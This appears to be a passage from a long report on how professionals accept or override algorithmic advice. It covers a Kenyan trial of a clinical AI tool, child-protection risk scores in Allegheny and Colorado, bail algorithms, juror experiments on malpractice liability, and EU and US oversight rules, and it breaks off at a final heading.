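A larger trial of AI Consult's effect on patients began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and no author was affiliated with OpenAI, though three worked for Penda. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

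Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw results favour care without the tool and the adjusted results favour care with it, because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, for instance because the patients there are sicker, the raw figures will make the tool look worse than it is. Adjusting for the clinic is therefore right, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak support for a benefit. NPR reported "a 23%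 decrease in treatment failures" without mentioning that there were slightly more failures with the tool before adjustment.

The trial was too small to reliably detect anything less than a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that researchers would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more failure per 1,000 patients.

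The control group may also have performed better than clinicians who had never used AI Consult. About half of Penda's clinicians had used the tool until the previous week, and random assignment would have put many of them in the control group. If they had learned from it, as the first study suggests, they will have kept some of its benefit after losing access.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits and again preferred those written with AI Consult. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. But in checks on particular conditions, clinicians with the tool were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly, diagnose high blood pressure or recognise malnutrition in children, although few patients had some of these problems. Either the gains were in other parts of care, or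 some of them were mainly in the notes.

The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, and clinicians who had it spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the coaching may partly explain the extra three minutes in the first study.

### Were clinicians right to reject red alerts?

The trial did not reward clinicians for following the tool or enforce its use. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

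The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and rejected some or all of it in the other 805. The published totals imply that the panel approved between 11% and 35% of those 805 decisions. The lower figure assumes that it approved all 195 decisions to follow the advice, which leaves 89 approvals among the 805. The higher figure assumes that it approved none of the 195, so that all 284 approvals were among the 805. By comparison, auditors of drug alerts have usually approved about half of prescribers' overrides.

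This is some of the strongest evidence in these cases that professionals wrongly dismissed good advice. But the panel compared the clinicians' notes with the model's recommendations, and clinicians seldom write down why they did not do something. The patient may have refused a blood test or been unable to pay for it, or the clinic may have run out of the medicine. The panel also read the model's advice before judging the clinician, which may have made any other course look like a mistake. A clinician who followed the most important part of the advice but left out a minor test counts as having followed it only partly.

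In the first study's survey, clinicians described red alerts that they had good reason to reject. One had prescribed injections because the patient was vomiting everything, had put this in the notes, and still received a red alert. Another complained that the software marked the treatment as incomplete when the patient needed only a single immediate dose. Several wanted advice that matched Kenyan guidelines and the medicines their clinics had in stock.

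Penda could find out how common such cases are by asking clinicians for a short reason when they leave a visit in red, then having a panel judge those visits without seeing the model's advice. It would have to ask only some of the time, because clinicians who were asked at every visit would soon give the same empty answers that prescribers give to drug alerts.

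## Risk scores in child protection and bail decisions

Child-protection workers and judges have used risk scores for years, and like doctors they may reject them. But their decisions often determine whether anyone can find out if the score was right. A panel of physicians could read Penda's notes and judge which red alerts the clinicians should have followed. That kind of review is not possible for a family that the authorities never visited, or for a defendant who stayed in jail until his trial.

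### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, records about 15,000 calls a year to its child-maltreatment hotlines, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The agency can't investigate every report, and needless investigations burden families, so hotline workers "screen in" some reports for investigation and screen out the rest. A child can die if they miss a danger. They have little time to consider the caller's account and hundreds of items of administrative data about the family.

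In August 2016 Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses administrative data into a score from 1 to 20. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which the county used until November 2018. One of its two models estimated how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years if it investigated. The other estimated how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the agency did not investigate, so neither model predicted abuse itself.

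For each referral, workers saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in it. Each point on the scale covers 5% of children, so scores of 15 to 20 would cover 30% if each child had only one score. But 58% of the children in referrals where workers had a choice were in this "high risk" group, probably because a family with several children has several chances of a high score.

The caseworker made her recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then read her report, saw the score and made the final decision. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", but the supervisor could still screen it out through an override process.

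### When the scores were wrong

After the launch, a fault in the database queries made the tool read some facts about families as zero, including parts of their child-welfare history. Many scores were slightly wrong and a few were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether workers would follow a wrong score. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score workers saw. Their data cover 11,802 referrals, excluding those the agency was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

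The tool changed which families workers screened in. They screened in about 45% of all referrals both before and after its introduction, but among referrals that qualified for the mandatory label, the share rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers also sometimes overrode the tool. They screened in 66% of the referrals it labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the referrals whose true score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score had been too low, and to 15% of the others. The workers seem to have picked out families who needed help, although the same agency decided who received it.

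Workers could resist the wrong scores without noticing the fault. They could still hear the caller and look up the correct records, so they only had to judge the family independently. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less able to screen calls without one.

Among referrals that should have had the mandatory label, workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This calls for caution, because if seeing the correct label made no difference, it is hard to see how the label raised the screen-in rate from 58% to 71%. Perhaps the launch made workers study the records more carefully, or perhaps the families with faulty scores differed from the rest.

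The recalculated scores may also contain information that workers did not have at the time. Some mismatches arose because the case file had changed, for instance when a different adult became the suspected abuser. If an investigation revealed this, the recalculated score could have risen because the worker had screened the family in, and she would then appear to have noticed that the original score was too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did. Repeating the analysis with only the false zeros corrected would show whether they are right.

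It is also unclear how much automation bias there was. Workers screened in 57% of the wrongly labelled referrals, more than the 45% average, but many of those families had true scores only slightly below the threshold and might have warranted a visit anyway.

### What screeners knew that the score did not

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. They report that four things influenced how much workers relied on the score: what workers knew about the case that was not included in the model, how they rated the tool's abilities against their own, pressure from the organisation, and their awareness that the model predicted something other than what they were deciding.

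The first influence is the screener's private information. The tool summarises administrative records, but the screener has spoken to a caller who is worried about the child today. She can ask what the caller saw and call back if something is missing.

Organisational pressure can make a worker follow a score she does not believe. If overriding a "mandatory" label means extra work and a conversation with a supervisor, some workers will follow it to avoid the trouble. The share of labels that workers follow is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust the tool.

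GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the research group's own summary of Cheng's study, describes a worker who looked at parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker disregarded a prison term from ten years ago because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The model also used criminal history, so the worker was giving the same information a different weight, which Grove and Meehl thought clinicians did badly. The model's weight is probably better for predicting whether the child will enter foster care within two years, since it comes from thousands of past cases, but the worker may well be right about whether the child is in danger tonight.

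The tool had been in use for about five years, and many workers still saw it as a missed opportunity to complement their own abilities. The evidence comes from few decisions, however. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and watched supervisors decide 14 cases. They could explain how workers reasoned, but they did not learn what happened to the children.

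### Overrides and racial disparity

Cheng and colleagues studied whether workers increased or reduced the tool's racial disparities. They compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family with a score of 15 or more and no others. They reported that workers reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20 percentage points under that policy to 9.

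The county then supplied better data. The old identification numbers had sometimes merged several children into one. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated every calculation. The table gives the corrected shares of children screened in.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
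| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' decisions showed a clearly smaller racial gap than the imaginary agency's. But the workers' gap was almost the same before the tool arrived, so they mostly avoided a disparity that full automation would have introduced. The imaginary agency would also have investigated about a quarter more of these children than the workers did, which the real agency could hardly have managed. Those extra investigations may explain some of the imaginary agency's larger gap, but probably not all of it, since its investigation rate was 36% higher for Black children, while the workers' rate was 16% higher for them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a gap alone does not prove unfairness, because one group of children may be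 at greater risk.

Other studies of the same tool suggest that it narrowed the gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a slight fall in the screening rate for Black children and a slight rise for white children. Rittenhouse (2026) found smaller disparities in screening and removals from home after the tool was introduced, and the error rates suggested that children of both races had benefited. According to Cheng and colleagues, an evaluation commissioned by the county found that the tool reduced disparities in screening but may have increased disparities in accuracy.

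The correction reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the tool alone was right for 48.4% and workers using it were right for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither could be called more accurate.

Both figures are close to 50%, but the workers were not guessing. The calculation scores their decisions against the outcomes the tool is built to predict. If a worker screens in a family, and a visit and practical help then make the home safe enough for the child to stay, the decision counts as an error because the child did not enter foster care. The researchers compare this to judging a player "at a game they are not actually playing".

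### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates the family. They ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county with a similar tool built by the same developers. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new referrals and must agree on a decision. They investigate about 30% of referrals. Teams could see each child's score for about half of the households, chosen at random. For the other households, a team member looked up the referral in the same way but found no score. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

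The score predicted how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. It used the family's history but not the new allegation. Even the highest score, 20, meant a 48% chance of removal, and a score of 15 meant a 14% chance. Managers trained staff not to decide on the score alone. State law requires staff to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history. It also bars them from investigating a family with a long history if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect.

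Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as injuries and emergency visits that proper care might have prevented. Children whose risk scores were visible averaged 0.05 standard deviations lower on this index (P = .046). They had 21% fewer admissions with an injury, or about three fewer per 100 children (P = .068). New reports and removals did not change significantly, but the trial was too small to reliably detect even a large change in removals.

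The teams achieved this without following the score. With or without it, they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, and the total number of investigations stayed the same. Seeing the scores changed which children they investigated among those with the same score. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams could see the scores, compared with 6% when they could not. Children whom the teams screened out also had fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards, although this difference was only marginally significant.

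The children seem to have done better, even though someone auditing overrides would have concluded that these teams ignored the tool. Premature babies also did better when staff could see a heart-rate score that required no action. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together the family's past, which left more attention for the current allegation. In the meeting notes, teams with scores more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". The benefit was largest in complicated cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in the notes. Their explanation is plausible, but the changes in wording were small, and the notes can't show that these changes led to better decisions.

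The main result is also fragile. The index's six components were specified in advance, but the index itself was not, and its confidence interval barely excludes zero. The effect is also large for a change in who gets a visit. If the tool changed that decision for one child in ten (an illustrative figure), each newly investigated child would have had to gain half a standard deviation. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial differed from the rest by 0.46 standard deviations. The trial is part of a research programme led by two developers of such tools, though the random assignment and outside hospital records protect against the most obvious biases.

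The findings on race are weaker still. Without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with it they investigated both at similar rates. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some comparison groups had as few as 23. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities, but a software error had produced that result.

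Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should have required teams to investigate the highest-scoring families, as Allegheny's mandatory label was meant to do. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Teams that saw the score had already found most of the children that such a requirement would have caught.

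### Overrides whose outcome nobody sees

In a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant may go home until trial. A risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released. Researchers can directly check a judge's decision to override the score only when it leads to release. If the judge releases a defendant with a high score, researchers can see whether he misses court or is arrested again. If she detains a defendant with a low score, they cannot observe what he would have done if released.

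In an invented example, an algorithm recommends release for 1,000 defendants. A strict judge releases 800 of them, of whom 80 (10%) miss court, and detains the other 200. If she had released those 200 as well, anywhere from none to all of them might have missed court, so the overall rate could have been anywhere from 8% to 28%. That range is too wide to show whether she was right to detain them.

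Using released defendants to estimate how detained defendants with the same recorded details would have behaved assumes that the judge noticed nothing about the detained defendants beyond those details. But whether judges notice more is what the researcher wants to find out. If a detained defendant told the judge in court that he planned to leave the state, the behavior of a released defendant with the same recorded details is no guide to what he would have done.

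It is better to compare judges who differ in strictness, provided the court assigns cases at random. Suppose a second judge receives 1,000 similar defendants and releases 900, of whom 108 miss court. That is 100 more releases and 28 more missed hearings than under the strict judge, so the people whom only she would detain miss court about 28% of the time. This is nearly three times the rate among those she released, which suggests that she recognized some of the higher-risk defendants. But 72 of every 100 would have attended, so she still has to weigh their time in jail against the missed hearings.

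The subtraction works only if the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release, plus 100 more. If the two judges worry about different kinds of defendant, the extra failures come from a mixture of people, and 28% is not the failure rate of any actual group. The method also can't measure how often the 100 people whom both judges detain would have missed court. To decide whether the strict judge did better than the algorithm, researchers would need to know how often the 100 people the algorithm ranked as riskiest would have missed court, but they can't observe this for those who are in jail.

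Another approach is to randomize whether the score is shown, as in Colorado, and compare all the defendants whose judge saw it with all those whose judge did not. This measures the effect of the tool without evaluating each override. Grimon and Mills cite one such study of court decisions, but it covered only one judge.

### What judges did with their scores

Reformers expected bail scores to reduce the number of people in jail sharply and permanently. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise early studies that found a much smaller fall or none. Researchers attributed this largely to judges, who varied widely in how often they followed the scores' recommendations.

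According to Cheng and colleagues, a study by Albright found that when Kentucky judges used an algorithm's recommendations, the gap between Black and white defendants was wider than under either the judges' earlier decisions or the recommendations alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to judges following the recommendations more often in counties with more white residents, and overriding low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black. These overrides have the problem described above, because they keep people in jail who might have caused no trouble. The Kentucky judges and the Allegheny screeners had similar freedom to override, but their decisions had opposite effects on disparity, so discretion does not in itself reduce or increase an algorithm's bias.

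Some judges may improve on an algorithm while others do worse. Grimon and Mills cite a study by Angelova and colleagues both as an example of questionable overrides and as evidence that experts can partly correct an algorithm with contextual information. Both can be true if some judges override well and others badly. A court that restricted every judge's discretion would then lose the good overrides too, and a court that looked only at judges' average performance would not identify those who override badly.

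A study of sentencing in Maryland resembles the Allegheny accident. Researchers examined how judges responded when staff had miscalculated recommended sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly light for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly heavy. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high, so they were more likely to let through errors that favoured investigation. Both groups may have been checking hardest for the mistake they feared most, though neither study measured their fears.

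### Both errors among West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how often the same people accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. The participants were 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, while both groups were counted as rejecting correct advice in about 45%. That 45% probably includes many trials in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. The cadets' 516 trials are almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they would have received AI advice, whether or not it contradicted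 them. The advice was correct in roughly half of these, or about 260, and the researchers counted 229 rejections. But cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so their first answer must often have agreed with the correct advice, and keeping it would not be a rejection. The experiment therefore supports the finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public better than it supports the claim that people reject good advice more readily than they accept bad advice.

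### Differences from medicine

Screeners and judges get lopsided feedback, as Copenhagen's dispatchers did, but they learn about opposite kinds of mistake. A screener who orders a needless investigation can find out when the investigator closes the case. If she wrongly screens out a child, she may hear nothing unless someone reports the family again or the child is badly hurt. A judge hears about defendants she released who committed new crimes, but never learns which of those she detained would have caused no trouble. Screeners may therefore come to believe that most investigations are unnecessary, and judges that release is dangerous, whatever the truth about the cases they don't see. A hospital doctor who dismisses an alert, by contrast, can usually see how the patient is doing the next morning.

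The tools also differ in what they leave out. Radiologists and their AI examined the same X-ray, and the radiologists erred by treating the AI's figure as separate evidence. In Colorado, the score covered the family's past and the caller described the present, so the two overlapped much less. Staff also knew exactly what the tool had not considered. Grimon and Mills think this division of information may have been essential, and suggest that giving a tool more data is not always better when a person makes the final decision. Some overlap remained, because teams could still look up the family's history themselves and count it twice.

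In most of the medical cases, staff agreed with the software's purpose. Nobody in Copenhagen disputed that dispatchers should recognise a cardiac arrest. In child protection, however, a worker can accept that a family is likely to lose a child to foster care and still be right to screen out the referral, if the new allegation is trivial or an investigator visited last month. In Colorado, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so the useful question for them was how much good another visit would do. Nashville's doctors faced a similar question, because the score estimated a child's risk of a clot but not how much the drug would reduce it.

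The child-protection system itself also decides which children enter foster care. If investigators have been too quick to remove children from poor families, a model trained on their decisions will give such families high scores, and later removals will seem to confirm the scores. The sepsis scores had the same weakness, since a patient counted as septic only if staff had treated him for it. Hospital records partly avoid the problem because the child-protection agency does not write them. A worker who screens out a family with a score of 19 may be disagreeing with the model's estimate, with past decisions to remove children, or with the idea that a high risk calls for an investigation, and the override log does not distinguish between these reasons.

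## Liability, reputation and the right to the final decision

An override log proves that a professional rejected a score, though it may not show why. If the child is hurt or the patient dies, a lawyer can put that entry before a court. Most research on this risk concerns doctors and relies on hypothetical cases, because courts have decided few real ones involving medical AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for the health service in England has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor.

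### How jurors judge a dismissed alert

In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked 282 people to act as jurors. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes the invented case. A 50-year-old came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms, and a radiologist read a brain scan to check for bleeding. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient therefore received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

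Some jurors learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result. The others learned that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. All the jurors then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table compares their answers with those from an earlier experiment by Bernstein's group, which had more than 1,300 participants and included a similar case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the earlier figures.

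| Experiment | What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| 2025 | The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too, and jurors knew how often it does so | About 33% |
| 2025 | The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| 2026 | The AI found it; the radiologist read once | 75% (106 of 142) |
| 2026 | The AI found it; the radiologist first read without AI | 53% (74 of 140) |

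The gap between the last two rows is about 22 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 11 to 33. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and the extra reading didn't help the patient, so the jurors were responding to the procedure. They may have taken the first reading as evidence of an independent opinion, or given the radiologist credit for looking twice. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a third version in which the radiologist reads twice and sees the AI's result both times.

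Bernstein calls the rise from 56% to nearly 75% an "AI penalty". Reading first without AI seems to remove almost all of it, but the 2026 experiment had no group without AI, and the two samples may have differed.

Jurors were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. The 33% in the table comes from jurors who were told the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. A radiologist who has dismissed a correct alert would want them to hear the positive predictive value instead, the share of alerts that are correct. Jurors consider a single alert and already know that it was right. If they learned that 86 of every 100 such alerts are false, as in the invented intensive-care example, they would be closer to the position the doctor was in when she dismissed it.

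A hospital that introduces double reading to protect its radiologists should also check how it affects patients. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result takes longer and, as in breast screening, may reduce automation bias but increase mistaken dismissals of alerts. According to AJMC (2026), it is unknown whether double reading protects the radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

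### Following the AI counted for more than standard care

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) analysed ratings by 1,356 American adults, each of whom read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed her. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

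When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants gave accepting the advice an average reasonableness score of 5.77 and rejecting it 3.87. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, five times the standard one, they gave accepting the advice 5.09 and rejecting it 4.55. They therefore thought it more reasonable to follow the AI's advice and give the unusual dose than to reject that advice and give the standard dose.

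Doctors who had followed the AI scored 1.22 points higher on average than those who had defied it, both among those who gave standard care (5.77 vs. 4.55) and among those who departed from it (5.09 vs. 3.87). Doctors who gave standard care scored 0.68 points higher than those who didn't, whether or not they had followed the AI. Following the AI therefore made nearly twice as much difference to the score as giving standard care.

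Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans and Germans. They included German physicians because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. The table applies the same subtraction to both studies and averages the two gaps. (The newer paper prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07 on a scale that ends at 7. The table assumes 6.07.)

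| Group | Points for following the AI | Points for standard care |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| American adults, 2023 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| German adults | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| German physicians | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Among Americans, the penalty for overriding the AI shrank by about two-thirds. People may have become more familiar with AI's mistakes, or the samples may have differed. The German physicians gave the AI's advice more weight than German laypeople did, which could disadvantage a German doctor who overrides it. But this estimate is imprecise because the sample included only 248 physicians, all from four academic hospitals.

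Real trials differ from these experiments. Jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides and discuss the case with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. The experimental scenarios also begin with a patient who has already been harmed, whereas a doctor's actual risk of liability depends partly on how likely the harm is, as Tobia and colleagues point out. A doctor with good grounds for thinking the advice is dangerous may therefore protect herself best by rejecting it.

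Courts also need not treat the dismissal of good advice as negligence. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor who declines to defer to a more accurate machine is not automatically negligent, because the law asks what a human decision-maker could reasonably grasp and act on. The law is unsettled in the other direction too. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

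### Accepting advice to avoid blame

Liability can change a decision even when it does not change the doctor's opinion of the patient. In the threshold rule, the harm of acting needlessly (H) and the benefit of acting in time (B) both fall on the patient. Suppose that a doctor also counts a cost to herself, L, if she dismisses a recorded alert and the patient gets worse. She will then act when

p > H ÷ (H + B + L)

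In the earlier example, B was nine times H, so the threshold was 10% and a 4% risk was low enough for the doctor to dismiss the alert. If L is 20 times H, her threshold drops to 3.3%. She will then act on the alert even though she believes the patient would be better off if she didn't, which doctors call defensive medicine.

In *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians' understanding of risk and uncertainty* (Burns, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), general practitioners in Cornwall describe this pressure. The researchers gave nine GPs three written cases in which a harmless explanation was the most likely, and asked them to think aloud. Once the GP had a plan, the researchers added a result the GP had not requested: an early-warning score suggesting sepsis, a blood test suggesting a clot in the lung, or a cancer risk score. None of these came from AI, but an unrequested AI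 alert puts a doctor in much the same position.

The new result dominated the consultation. One GP felt compelled to discuss it with the patient and probably to act on it. Another said it led to defensive medicine, "which feels awful". A third worried about a sepsis score of five. The patient might turn out to have sepsis with or without the score, this GP said, but now "it's been documented", and anyone reviewing the case would raise it.

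A GP who did nothing therefore had to justify that decision to the patient, colleagues and anyone who might later investigate. Some would share the decision with the patient. One admitted they would be more defensive with a patient who seemed likely to sue, although this "isn't clinically right". Others would consult a colleague and record the conversation. They had in mind the Bolam principle in English law, under which an act is not negligent if clinicians of similar standing would have done the same.

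That principle may help explain why clinicians do not always comply with alerts, even when their responses are permanently recorded. Prescribers override about four in five drug-interaction alerts, although software logs every override. A doctor who dismisses an alert that all her colleagues dismiss has little to fear, but she is harder to defend if the alert is rare and warns of a disease that can kill.

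Some of the GPs challenged the sepsis score. One noted that none of the patient's readings was far from normal and that his blood pressure might always be a little low. The blood pressure is a good reason to discount the score if old records confirm that it is usually low. The mild readings are a weaker reason, because such a score is meant to catch patients in whom several small abnormalities add up. Another GP objected that the score was not validated in primary care. This is a fair reason to doubt the number, since sepsis is rarer there, but it does not show that this patient is well.

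The researchers designed the cases to produce a conflict and to rule out waiting, and some of the GPs already knew the interviewer, who is also a GP. The interviews show how the pressure works but not how often it changes what doctors do. Radiologists also have reason to feel this pressure. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions store the AI's findings permanently with the images, and that more than 52% of breast radiologists in one survey named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

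Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than the fact that the system made it. A specific reason helps later readers check the decision. But a doctor worried about being sued may record the reason easiest to defend, and the record will then be no more reliable than the stock answers that prescribers pick from a menu.

### How colleagues and patients see doctors who use AI

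Jurors in these experiments penalised doctors for rejecting an AI's advice. Colleagues and patients seem to penalise them for using it at all.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a fictional physician choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the physician's average rating for clinical skill was 5.93 when the story did not mention AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when AI was the main tool for making it. The same clinicians rated such tools as slightly useful for accuracy. They had volunteered from a mailing list of about 4,000 in the summer of 2024, so they may not represent their colleagues, and opinions may have shifted since.

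Patients' reactions are milder. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults each saw an advertisement for a family doctor. On a 5-point scale, they rated the doctor's competence at 3.85 when the advertisement did not mention AI and 3.66 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis. Their willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16. Ratings were also lower when the advertisement said the doctor used AI for paperwork.

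*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects among 1,030 Americans. Participants were also less willing to follow the treatment plan of a doctor who used AI. The effect was stronger among people under 45, so the penalty may not fade as younger patients replace older ones, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. They compared doctors who use AI with doctors who advertised that they never do, and that unusual promise may itself have appealed to some participants.

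These participants also knew nothing about the doctor beyond the advertisement. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, most people said their opinion of their own doctor would not change if she used AI, and some said they would think more highly of her. People may be polite about a doctor they know, but they also have better evidence about her than one line in an advertisement.

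These studies suggest that a doctor's reputation suffers less if she decides first and uses the AI as a check, though none of them asked about a doctor who consults an AI and then overrules it. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 63% of 524 American adults most trusted a diagnosis that the physician made alone, and 27% most trusted one where the physician consulted AI afterwards. Only 8% preferred the AI to go first. Jurors were also more lenient towards the radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Doctors therefore have personal reasons to decide before consulting the AI, whether or not doing so gives the most accurate diagnoses.

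### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stop it. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, particularly when the system makes recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to decide, in any situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

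Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention alerts that are wrongly dismissed. It lets people override a system's output but does not protect them from the consequences, which are left to each country's liability law. Still, a rule that dispatchers must obey every cardiac-arrest alert, which Zicari's team considered for Copenhagen, would be hard to reconcile with Article 14.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency calls. The 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

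The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software be intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. American law has no general requirement that clinicians be able to conduct such a review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but it cannot drop the condition because it is in the statute.

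The exemption never covers software that analyses medical images. A chest X-ray tool is therefore a device however well its output is explained, and the FDA can authorise one that shows only a probability. The radiologists who could not tell why their AI's result differed from their own were using a lawful product. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices in a similar way to how physicians are evaluated (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*), but the paper does not change the rules.

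### Who should have the final decision?

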